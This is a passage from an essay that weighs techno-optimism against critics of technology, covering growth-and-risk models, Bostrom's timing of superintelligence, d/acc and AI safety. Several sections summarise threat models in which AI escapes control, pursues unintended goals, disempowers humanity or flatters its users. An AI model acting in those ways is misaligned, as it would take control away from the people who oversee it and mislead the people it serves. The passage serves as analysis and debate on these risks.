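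The critics have a partial answer, because not every refusal has to be worldwide. A school in Greystones can refuse smartphones even if children in Brazil have them. When a technology harms mainly the people who adopt it, a community can refuse it on its own, and most of what Borgmann and Berry objected to is of this kind. A ban on mirror bacteria would have to be worldwide, but inspectors could probably enforce it by watching a few laboratories and suppliers for as long as the work stays difficult. The full Panopticon is necessary only for a technology that is both cheap to make and catastrophic in one person's hands.

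They can also object that the surveillance Bostrom describes is needed because people keep inventing things. He says himself that good enough policing and world government would make it safe for technological development to continue. If new inventions make the surveillance necessary, it seems fair to count it among the drawbacks of technology.

But stopping now wouldn't remove the need for policing, since people already know how to enrich uranium and grow anthrax. Hsu raised the same problem about Skrbina's plan to return to the technology of 1200. If Bostrom's tags ever became necessary, everyone would have to wear one, including an Amish farmer who had never owned a phone.

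## What do techno-optimists answer?

An Amish farmer who has never owned a phone could still die in a nuclear war. Critics of technology see this danger as a reason to regret what people have invented. Techno-optimists answer that people should keep inventing, because the knowledge of how to build a bomb can't be erased and new inventions may provide better ways to stop one.

### An argument with four premises

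In a 2022 paper called "Techno-optimism", the philosopher John Danaher worked out what somebody would have to show in order to defend that view. The argument needs four premises, which run roughly like this:

1. Some account of what makes human life good or bad is correct, or at least acceptable.
2. Certain facts hold about how people live now, or will live.
3. By that account, those facts mean that the good outweighs the bad, or will.
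4. Technology has a lot to do with it.

Value-first critics mostly dispute the account of the good, not the facts.

Danaher considers five criticisms: that people disagree about values, that they get used to every improvement, that growth may not last, that optimism is irrational, and that technology isn't enough by itself. He concludes that strong forms of techno-optimism fail but that a modest form may be defensible. On the modest view, people acting together can build technologies and institutions that would make the good prevail, and they are more likely to try if they believe this. Ivan Illich, who wanted citizens to set limits on their tools, could have agreed with most of this modest view.

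In his 2023 manifesto, Marc Andreessen defends a very strong form of techno-optimism, claiming that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology caused. His examples include heating for cold, vaccines for pandemics and the internet for isolation. The internet is a poor example, because people in Castelo's experiment felt better after losing internet access on their phones. Andreessen also lists "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle among his enemies, but an optimist who treats people looking for harm as enemies will be slow to learn of any.

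The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that all evils come from a lack of knowledge, because people could achieve anything the laws of physics allow if they knew how. This is a claim about what is possible, and he expects new problems to keep arriving forever. Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, likewise distinguishes expecting things to go well from resolving to make them go well, and calls his own view "solutionism".

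Deutsch and Crawford can be optimists without predicting that good will prevail. This makes their optimism easier to defend, but it leaves more of the criticism unanswered. Someone could agree with Deutsch that every problem has a solution and still expect rival governments to build a weapon before anyone finds a defence against it.

### Wealth, choice and cold nights

Andreessen admits that machines take some choices away from people, but he argues that abundance gives back more because it leaves people free to decide how to live. In 1800 about three-quarters of American workers farmed, and few had much choice. Fewer than two in a hundred farm now. Someone who wants Wendell Berry's farming life can still try it, and her sister can choose to become a dentist.

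Optimists can say much the same about skill and meaning. People are still free to bake bread or heat a house with logs, and a person with free evenings and some money can learn the violin, which most farm labourers in 1800 could not.

This is a good answer when people can act alone, but a much weaker one when they need others to join them. For example, a student who wants her friends to make plans without TikTok can't buy that, however rich she is. Freethink's *How to be a techno-optimist*, a popular account of Danaher's paper, calls it curious that people get excited about the latest iPhone while talking gloomily about technology in general. Collective traps may explain part of this.

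But poor societies had collective traps too. For centuries Chinese mothers bound their daughters' feet because a girl with natural feet might not find a husband. Around 1900, families began pledging not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, and in many places the custom died out within a generation. Giving up modern technology wouldn't free people from this kind of pressure.

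Optimists answer people who want to keep natural limits by arguing that nature was never hospitable to humans. Deutsch observes that a winter night in Oxfordshire, where he lives, would kill an unprotected person within hours. He concludes that people have provided nearly all of their own life support, starting with clothes and fire.

Nick Bostrom made the point about death in "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005). A dragon demands thousands of people to eat every day. Because nobody can kill it, wise men say that being eaten is natural and gives life its dignity. When engineers propose a missile, these arguments delay the project, and many more people die. The fable is a fair warning about how people talk themselves into accepting what they can't change. It doesn't refute Leon Kass, though, because he thinks people benefit from knowing that their time is short, and nobody in the story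 benefits from the dragon.

### Is it safe to stop?

Optimists also deny that stopping technological development would be safe. A society that stopped inventing but still had a small risk of destroying itself each year would almost certainly do so eventually. With a constant 0.1 per cent yearly risk of existential catastrophe, humanity has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

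The calculation is right, but the conclusion depends on where the risk comes from. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that humanity had a 1 in 6 chance of suffering an existential catastrophe in the next century, or nearly 0.2 per cent a year. More than half of this risk came from AI, which a society that had stopped in time would never face. He put the combined risk from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 3 in 1,000 per century. If those were the only dangers left, the chance of surviving 1,000 years would be 97 per cent. People already know so much biology that the risk of engineered pandemics might remain too. If it stayed at Ord's estimate, the chance would be about 69 per cent.

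David Skrbina's world of 1200 would do even better if it lasted. A study of natural disasters and extinct species puts the natural risk of human extinction below 1 in 870,000 a year, which would give humanity at least a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years. The argument that stagnation is unsafe therefore applies best to people who want to stop with today's weapons still in place. The better objection to Skrbina is that his world probably wouldn't stay in 1200, and would then have to face the dangerous inventions again.

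### Getting through the danger faster

The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment firm, turned this into a formal model. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* quotes an earlier remark of Aschenbrenner's that gives the idea: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

In the simplest version, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) present in *Existential Risk and Growth*, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Adding up the risk from every year gives the cumulative risk *X*, and

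chance of surviving for ever = e^(−*X*)

Faster growth shortens the time people spend at each level of technology. If some future level is safe, growing faster lowers the total risk of catastrophe, even if the levels on the way there are more dangerous than today's. If no level is ever safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so growing faster can't make survival less likely.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that today's technology will last a century and carries a risk of 0.1 per cent a year. The risk then rises to 0.5 per cent a year for another century, after which people find lasting safety.

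| | Survive 100 years | Survive 300 years | Survive for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 90% | 74% | 0% |
| Go on at normal speed | 90% | 55% | 55% |
| Go twice as fast | 74% | 74% | 74% |

Speeding up technology is clearly the best choice for people who care about the very distant future. But it is the most dangerous choice for everyone alive now and their children, because the century of high risk arrives sooner. For the first 600 years, stopping is safer than continuing at normal speed. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

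The model has other limits, several of which its makers point out. It assumes that all technology speeds up together. If safety depends on something that improves at its own pace, such as trust between governments, faster invention can outpace it. The makers give an example in which this lowers the chance of survival to zero.

Some dangers also come from taking a particular step, such as switching on an AI that nobody understands, rather than from living at a certain level of technology. If each step carries a fixed risk, taking the steps sooner doesn't change the total risk, and never taking them avoids it. If running several risky experiments at once is worse than running them one by one, speed does harm. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies the distinction to an AI laboratory considering a pause. Pausing removes the danger of the next step but not the danger from existing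 systems, so waiting another month is worthwhile only if it reduces the later danger by more than that month adds.

In a December 2025 revision of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but a much weaker one against slowing a single technology, such as AI, that may be far more dangerous than the rest.

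### When safety is worth more than growth

The simplest model gives no reason to believe that a safe level exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner provide a reason by adding a government that can give up some consumption to reduce risk. A poor country will accept dangerous factories because it badly needs what they make. As people get richer, another 10 per cent of income matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they pay for safety. Risk therefore rises with wealth at first and then falls, as some kinds of pollution have done.

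They took this idea partly from the Stanford economist Charles Jones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that in Jones's 2016 model, inventors can work on either ordinary products or safety, and society increasingly prefers safety as it grows richer. Health care fits this pattern, since Americans spent about 5 per cent of national income on it in 1960 and spend about 18 per cent now.

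Critics of technology can also use this argument. If rich people rationally prefer safety to growth, Americans and Germans already have an economic reason to accept slower growth in return for less danger, whether or not they share Borgmann's view of the hearth. Tanzanians have much less reason to. The argument also depends on governments acting on what their citizens want. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that faster growth typically raises risk only if it adds to the danger directly or if there are "sufficiently extreme policy failures". An arms race could easily be such a failure.

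Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for growth. He imagines a planner who decides for everyone how long to run an AI that makes the economy grow very fast but might kill everybody in any given year. On one common assumption about the value of money, the planner runs it for 40 years. People become 55 times as rich but face a 1 in 3 chance of extinction, according to a summary by Markus Academy (2023), a Princeton seminar series.

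Under that assumption, called log utility, every doubling of income is equally good, however high income already is. Jones emphasises that the answer changes sharply if extra money loses its value faster than this. As a simplified illustration, suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 points.

- With log utility, becoming 55 times as rich adds ln 55, or about 4 points. A planner would accept up to a 40 per cent chance of immediate extinction to move everyone from 6 points to 10.
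- Suppose instead that a year is worth 7 − 1/*c* points, where *c* is income compared with today's. This corresponds to a "risk aversion coefficient" of 2. Nobody can then get above 7 points however rich they become, so the planner would never accept more than about 14 per cent.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a similar conclusion about AI that can do every job better than people. With what they consider realistic risk aversion, a benevolent planner would pay a great deal to reduce the chance of extinction, and might refuse to build such AI if some of the risk remained. The conclusion reverses only if utility grows without limit.

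So getting richer is a poor reason for people who are already comfortable to risk everyone's life. Living longer may be a better one, because extra years of healthy life don't lose their value in the way that extra possessions do. According to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones found that if AI also halved death rates, the acceptable risk of extinction would rise from 4 per cent to 25 per cent or more.

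### A dangerous operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) builds an argument on the prospect of longer lives. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, whereas opponents often compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die before long unless medicine improves enormously.

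He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Let *p* be the chance that it kills everyone at once, *L₀* the average number of years people have left without it, and *L₁* the number they would have with it. Let *q* be how much a later year is worth compared with a year now. Launching is better for people alive today if

(1 − *p*) × *q* × *L₁* > *L₀*

Bostrom sets *L₀* at 40 years, roughly world life expectancy minus the age of a typical person. He sets *L₁* at 1,400, the average lifespan if people's yearly risk of dying stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If later years are worth the same as present ones, launching makes sense at any risk below 97 per cent.

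This result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. The result also depends on *q*. Bostrom considers a *q* of 2, which means later life is twice as good. The values of *q* below 1 in this table are illustrations and don't come from him. The last column applies his method of discounting, in which people care 3 per cent less about each successive year. That shrinks the 40 years to about 18 and the 1,400 to about 33.

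| Worth of a later year (*q*) | Highest acceptable risk | With a 3% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 72% |
| 1 | 97% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 95% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 71% | None |
| 0.03 | 5% | None |

Without discounting, a critic would have to think very badly of the future to refuse the risk. Even someone who thinks life among superintelligent machines would be a tenth as good as life now should accept a 71 per cent risk. With a 3 per cent discount, anyone who values a later year at much less than 0.6 of a present one should accept no risk at all. Borgmann or Kaczynski could well have put the value that low for a world in which machines do everything. The dispute therefore depends on *q*, the value of a later year relative to a present one, which is a judgement about the good life and can't be settled with death rates. It also depends on whether people should care less about a year just because it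 is far away, and many philosophers think they shouldn't.

In practice people could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at *p₀* and falls steadily, and leaves discounting out again at first. The best time to launch is then

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p₀*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)]

Here *r* measures how fast safety improves, while *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400. If the risk is 50 per cent now and falls by a tenth every year, the formula gives a wait of about nine years, when the chance that a launch kills everyone is still 19 per cent. After that, the deaths during another year of waiting would outweigh the extra safety.

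Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then test it. He therefore advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should build the technology quickly, then pause for months or a few years before fully using it. He thinks the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. If researchers learned to slow ageing without superintelligence, everyone could wait longer.

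Bostrom also considers a view close to Kass's, that a person of about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. People who hold this view should favour much longer delays, because a launch would risk the lives of the young for extra years that hardly count. Bostrom replies that extra years look unattractive now because old people are so often ill and lonely. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but not much evidence about whether they would want a thousandth year as much.

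### Who agreed to the operation?

Some critics reject the whole sum. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes three main objections.

Bostrom counts only people who exist now, so he gives no weight to the loss of everyone who might have lived later. The omission is striking because he argued in 2003 that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

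The sum measures how long and how well people live, which may not be what they most want. Many would like their grandchildren to have a world to live in, whether or not they live to see it themselves. Häggström thinks the average person would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but it is plausible.

A patient consents to surgery, and Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. A dying woman could reply that nobody asked her to agree to a delay either. But she would die of a disease that nobody gave her, whereas a failed launch of superintelligence would kill healthy people who had refused to take part. Hans Jonas objected to gambling with humanity's existence for much the same reason.

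Bostrom notes that *p* in this sum could also stand for the share of people who die when superintelligence arrives. A launch certain to kill 97 of every 100 people would then pass the test, even though hardly anyone would compare it to surgery. It would pass because the three survivors would gain 4,200 years between them, more than the 4,000 that all 100 people would otherwise have had.

Bostrom acknowledges some of these limits himself. The paper is subtitled "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", and he leaves future generations for later work. He says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because nobody controls the timing. He also worries that a badly run pause might come too early, drive the work into secret military programmes, or become a permanent ban.

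Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", which would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere calculations. That is a little harsh, since philosophers often work out what follows from a view they only partly accept. But Häggström has a point, because a paper that disclaims policy advice shouldn't end with a slogan that sounds like policy advice. Bostrom's calculation shows that delay would harm some people, and anyone who proposes a long delay should be willing to say so. But it doesn't show that people alive today are entitled to risk everyone's future to save themselves.

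### Choosing what to speed up

Vitalik Buterin and the AI researcher Richard Ngo accept much of what optimists say about the past but don't want everything to go faster. Buterin's "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, means putting money and talent into technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them. His examples in a 2023 essay include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software, and tools that help readers judge whether a claim is true. He admires Switzerland, which is easy to defend because of its mountains and has long left a lot of power to local communities. He hopes technology can give other places a similar advantage.

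Value-first critics have good reason to like a focus on defensive technology. A village that refuses most technology still needs protection from other people's germs and weapons, and clean air protects people who never wanted a laboratory nearby. But defensive technology is hard to tell from offensive technology, since a program that finds security holes helps both the engineer who closes them and the thief who exploits them. Even perfect defence may also leave families eating dinner in separate rooms, which is the kind of harm these critics worry about.

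Buterin later doubted that defence would be ready in time. In "d/acc: one year later", from January 2025, he suggested making people legally liable for harm done with AI and, if that wasn't enough, preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from several international bodies. Each approval would work for every chip or for none, so no government could quietly exempt its own. This is far from the decentralised world he wants, but a temporary limit on computing power would be much less intrusive than watching everybody all the time.

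Ngo, who was working at OpenAI when he wrote this in 2023, thinks techno-optimism was right for nearly all of history. He complains that a malaria vaccine spent 23 years in trials. But he sees three growing dangers: larger wars, cruelty on an industrial scale, such as factory farming, and technologies that could let a careless or malicious person cause a disaster. He would still be an optimist if those were the only problems, but AI changes his mind because it may soon make decisions according to its own values. When people make free choices with powerful tools, they tend to push the world towards what people value, but nobody can assume that machines will do the same.

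Ngo's alternative is "techno-humanism", a term he takes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Crawford uses the same term for a more confident view. Ngo wants people to use science to understand their own values and institutions as well as they understand engines. For example, they could study how artificial minds acquire their motives, or try out new ways of voting online. Borgmann would probably have doubted that a family could learn from research why dinner matters, but they might at least learn how their phones affect it.

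Ngo also thinks speed gains people very little, since on a cosmic scale humanity has plenty of time and no way to start again if it loses control. That is true of humanity as a whole, but someone with a year to live could die before slower progress helps them.

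## Where do AI safety and this view agree and part?

Richard Ngo and Vitalik Buterin like technology in general but make an exception for AI, as do many people who work on AI safety. One of them could campaign both against superintelligence and for faster approval of malaria vaccines, so critics of technology may find it puzzling to have them as allies.

### Four points of comparison

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three camps in the AI debate by reading one text from each. For the camp that fears an existential catastrophe, they chose a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI expects that an AI much smarter than people would pursue goals nobody intended and would disempower or kill everyone. It wants governments to be able to halt AI development worldwide.

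For MIRI, the danger is a machine that its makers fail to control. Other safety researchers also worry about people who might use AI to make a pathogen or take over a country. Borgmann and Ellul worried about machines that work properly and belong to decent people.

The two sides also want to protect different things. AI safety researchers mostly want humanity to survive and keep control of its future, and they leave open what people should do with that future. This lets people who disagree about nearly everything else work together. Value-first critics want to protect particular goods that humanity could survive without, such as skilled work, worship and family dinners.

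| | Technology-as-threat view | AI safety | Techno-optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger | Technology that works as intended and crowds out a good life | AI that escapes control, or that somebody uses to cause a catastrophe | Poverty, disease and stagnation |
| What to protect | Particular goods, such as skill, family and worship | Humanity's survival and its control over its future | Growth and the freedom to invent |
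| Success | People live well with tools they have chosen | Advanced AI is safe, or nobody builds it | Abundance |
| Means | Refusal, custom and legal limits, or for a few people revolution | Technical research, regulation, treaties and pauses | Markets and invention, with little regulation |

The third camp in Oldenburg and Papyshev's study is made up of scholars who focus on present harms, such as surveillance and racial bias. The study represents them with a text by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which wants people to refuse harmful systems even when engineers could build them. This resembles the way an Amish district refuses some technologies, but the institute objects mainly to who holds power over whom, and a fairer distribution of power might satisfy it.

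### When survival counts as a catastrophe

The deepest disagreement is about a future in which nobody dies early and nothing goes wrong. Bostrom's 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. Humanity could die out. It could reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature, but in a hopelessly flawed way. It could reach maturity in good shape and later ruin its prospects. Or it could survive but never reach maturity, which Bostrom calls permanent stagnation.

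Under this classification, the England William Morris imagined would be an existential catastrophe if it lasted for ever, even though its people are healthy, equal and fond of their work. Total relinquishment of technology, even if meant to prevent such a catastrophe, would itself count as one.

The reasoning depends on three premises about the long future:

1. A life in the distant future matters as much as a life today.
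2. Other things being equal, it is better if more good lives are lived.
3. Advanced technology would make vastly more good lives possible.

Bostrom estimated that if Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives about a century, there will be 10¹⁶ more lives. If people instead spread through the reachable universe as software running on computers, he estimated at least 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or about 10⁵² lives of a century each. Morris's England could therefore last a billion years and still produce only one part in 10³⁶ of the possible lives. It probably wouldn't last nearly that long, because people without advanced technology couldn't deflect a large asteroid.

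Value-first critics can accept that future people matter. Hans Jonas based his ethics on responsibility to them, but he thought the duty was to make sure that humanity continues, not to make it as numerous as possible. On this view, people who look after the world well needn't feel they have failed because they didn't fill others. Critics can also reject the third premise. Borgmann, for example, would hardly have thought that a simulated mind with no hearth, neighbours or body was living a good life.

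Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe can cover this last objection, because it includes technologically mature worlds that are "flawed". If critics are right that a technologically mature world would make people into pets, that world would count as flawed. So the two sides could agree on the definition and still disagree about nearly every example.

People can also work on AI safety without accepting the second or third premise. A mother who thinks AI might kill her children has enough reason to oppose it. *Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, argues that the most influential approach to existential risk needlessly ties the study of extinction to a moral outlook that few people share. They are right that people can study extinction without holding that outlook.

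Bostrom counts only permanent losses as existential catastrophes, so someone who follows him could support a century-long ban on superintelligence, since a century is short compared with a billion years. The collapse Kaczynski wanted would count as an existential catastrophe if industry never recovered.

### Choosing the order of inventions

If stopping for ever would be a disaster and rushing ahead is dangerous, people could try to change the order in which inventions arrive. Bostrom recommended this in 2002 and called it differential technological development. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) developed the idea into a principle for governments and funders in *Differential technology development*. Some technologies reduce the risks of others, and some can replace more dangerous ones, as wind turbines can replace coal plants, so a government can reduce risk by influencing which arrive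 first. Sandbrink and colleagues argue that this can still help when a harmful technology has already spread widely.

Sandberg suggests in *Differential Technology Development* that the followers of the Chinese philosopher Mo Zi may have been among the first to try something similar. During the Warring States period, they spread knowledge of how to defend cities, hoping to make attacks impractical. This didn't save the smaller states, since the kingdom of Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BC.

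The strategy assumes that people can speed up one technology without speeding up another. In its own model, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* further assumes that having all possible technologies would be safe and that only some ways of getting there are dangerous.

Ellul and Kaczynski both denied that people can keep good technologies and discard bad ones. Ellul thought that techniques were too closely linked to separate. Kaczynski's example was medicine, where progress depends on chemistry, physics and computing, and advanced treatments need expensive equipment that only a rich, technologically progressive society can provide. The history of AI gives them some support. Companies developed fast graphics chips largely for video games, and researchers later found them excellent for training AI.

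But differential development can work even if helpful and harmful technologies can't be completely separated. Suppose, with invented dates, that a new weapon will arrive in 2035 and a defence against it in 2040. A research programme brings the defence forward by eight years and, because the two share some science, also brings the weapon forward by three. Both now arrive in 2032, which removes the five years in which the weapon would have existed without a defence. Ellul's argument defeats the strategy only if work on the defence speeds up the weapon at least as much. That may be true of some AI research, but work on wind turbines clearly doesn't speed up coal power as much as it speeds up wind power.

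Borgmann's worry would remain even if the strategy worked, since central heating has never threatened to cause a disaster.

### Does AI belong with other technologies?

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think that people shouldn't judge AI by their view of technology in general. They call this a "bucket error", treating several different things as one. In the standard example, a girl thinks that being a writer means spelling correctly, so when someone points out a misspelt word, she protests that she can be a writer. Similarly, an optimist who likes vaccines may feel that he has to defend AI, and a critic who dislikes phones may feel that she has to oppose it. Ploughs, hair clips and computer viruses are all technology but have very little in common, and AI might belong with weapons or minds as much as with ploughs.

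Optimists reply that people who know little about a new technology should start from how earlier ones turned out, and that most turned out well. That is a reasonable starting point, but it should give way to specific evidence. It also doesn't settle the matter, because someone could think AI is 90 per cent likely to be wonderful and still find a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe far too high.

The bucket argument works well against anyone who thinks of technology as a collection of devices, but less well against Ellul. He was describing a single process, not generalising from ploughs to computers, and he would have expected that process to produce AI and then spread it.

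### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), an AI safety paper, comes very close to Ellul's position. It argues that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation even if no AI plotted against them and each AI system did the job its owner gave it.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, at least compared with how badly they could. People achieve some of this on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But they think much of it happens because these systems can't run without people. The importance of this dependence is easy to overlook because every economy so far has needed workers.

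When a woman in Chicago buys a cup of coffee, growers, shippers and baristas serve her because she has money, and she has money because somebody needs her work. In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of the economy. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. If AI can do nearly every task more cheaply, she has no other work to move to. Her employer may want to keep her, but firms that keep people will lose business to firms that don't. As she and others like her lose their wages, they also lose their influence over what the economy produces.

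Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this need did a lot to bring about public education and wider political rights. They compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies to states funded by oil, which need their citizens' work less and tend to be less accountable to them. A government with automated police and weapons would also no longer have to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd.

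Norway is a partial exception, since it has a lot of oil and is still a democracy. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil. This suggests that good institutions can outlast the need that produced them, though Norway's have done so for only a few decades.

Culture has depended on people too. A creed that ruined everyone who believed it would eventually run out of believers, which limited how harmful a successful creed could be. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly respond to most of what circulates, an idea could spread without healthy human believers. People who avoid AI may also find it hard to take part in the culture around them, as students without TikTok already do.

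These systems may not keep one another in check. For example, a government could tax AI companies heavily and pay everyone an income. That would replace the lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the government and public opinion.

In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are rich but have little say, and human culture survives as a lively minority culture, somewhat like those of many Indigenous peoples in North America. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford food.

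To explain the competitive pressure, the paper quotes MacInnes and colleagues, who wrote that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Ellul had said almost the same about technique, but he thought people had lost control long ago, while Kulveit and colleagues think AI would end a fairly good arrangement. They still hope to prevent this with taxes on AI, rules that keep people in charge of important decisions, and AI representatives that bargain on people's behalf, though they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

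*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts the loss of human influence over civilisation as an existential problem only if people also have no realistic way of getting it back. A value-first critic would object long before that, because a father who has let a machine raise his children has lost something even if he could take over again tomorrow.

Early evidence about individual users is mixed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) finds a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. With hundreds of millions of users, even that low rate would mean a lot of people. The paper also suggests that workers will compete with people assisted by AI before they compete with AI alone. If people who defer to their assistants get more done, deference could spread even if the results match human values less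 well.

### Would people really lose control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the scenario is convincing only if the AI systems are misaligned or a few people end up with nearly all the power. It says that people would own the AI systems and receive the profits, and that if the systems somehow earned their own wages, governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent. The leaders of the United States, China and a few companies would also have honest and brilliant AI advisers, and every reason to keep their power. Rob Wiblin raised the ownership objection in an interview with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

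This is a good answer to the claim that everybody would lose control, but it should reassure very few people. The richest tenth of US households own about nine-tenths of the shares held by US households, and most people in the world own none. Ownership may not last either. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, who had most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs.

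In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a comment by one of the paper's authors suggests that the dispute depends on whether people would find it easier or harder to cooperate if everyone had a loyal and very clever AI representative. AI diplomats might negotiate an end to an arms race, but they might also invent new ways to threaten one another, and the weaker side might refuse a deal it couldn't fully understand. Nobody knows which is more likely, and the commenter admits to being unsure.

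Critics of the paper also say that people will have time to respond because the process is gradual. Jedlička's complaint that such scenarios leave out popular resistance supports this argument. But people have known for years that they would prefer a world without certain apps, and most still use them.

### A machine that always obeys

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and suggests that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a very good thing. It argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, and that compared with such an AI they might be like a ten-year-old making big decisions. But a ten-year-old practises on small decisions and grows up, while people who handed over all the important decisions for good would not get better at making them.

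Suppose everyone had an AI that perfectly understood its user's wishes, never lied and always obeyed. Many safety researchers would call this a triumph, although some would still worry about arms races. Illich might accept it if people could easily do without it. Borgmann would see it as the ultimate device, because it could supply any good while requiring nothing of the user. Each user would resemble Kaczynski's hypothetical man who gets whatever he wishes for. A follower of C. S. Lewis would ask who had shaped the users' wishes.

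*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes how people could become dependent on obedient AI. As AI gets better at making decisions, people hand over more of them, until those who still decide for themselves get worse results. Institutions then begin to prefer the AI's decisions too. This closely resembles Illich's radical monopoly, except that people depend on AI advice instead of cars.

A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that an AI that satisfies people's preferences won't supply wisdom they lack, and calls this the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". If a man would rather not think about his drinking, a loyal AI can help him avoid thinking about it. An AI that made him face it would be better for him, but someone would first have to decide that his wish to be sober matters more than his wish to be left alone. So an AI that improves people has to take some decisions away from them.

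### AI designed for flourishing

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid both problems. Its authors include people at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They say that most alignment research aims to prevent harm, much as psychology once studied mainly illness, and that a system can obey every safety rule and still flatter its users and waste their time. They want AI that stays safe and also actively supports flourishing, in ways that users and communities choose for themselves.

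They accept more of the critics' case than one might expect. They write that large AI systems are "not neutral tools", because such systems shape what people notice and whom they trust. They recognise that people often prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to understanding. To deal with paternalism, they suggest that a person could authorise an AI to hold him to his own long-term goals. For example, a man who drinks could ask in advance for an AI that argues with him.

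Their most useful idea for a critic like Borgmann is to judge an assistant successful only if its user finishes the task and also becomes more able to do it, or at least to supervise it, without help. The results for Turkish pupils who got hints from GPT-4 instead of answers suggest that this is possible. Assistants that met this standard would answer much of the worry about lost skills, but not the worry that people will need one another less, since someone who becomes a better cook with an AI teacher may still eat alone.

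Competition is another problem. An assistant that makes its user work is less pleasant to use than one that doesn't, so a company that sells one may lose customers. The paper proposes many independent centres of oversight, partly so that no single company or government decides what a good life is. That would help prevent domination but could make the competition worse.

Ellul would probably have objected to the whole project, because the paper calls for research in which "human flourishing is a technical target". The researchers recognize that a measurable target can miss what matters, and warn against reducing well-being to a single score. But they still need evaluations and training data, and the value of the hour a nurse spends with a dying man is as hard to measure in a benchmark as in a hospital budget.

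An Amish district would find positive alignment most useful if the AI could advise people not to use it. A well-designed assistant might tell a lonely widower to talk to it less and join a choir. If companies sold assistants that regularly did this, and people kept buying them, that would be good evidence against Ellul's view.

### Who wants to slow AI, and why

People who disagree on these points have still signed the same statement. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published a short call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported doing so.

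The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, along with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry. Other signatories include Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

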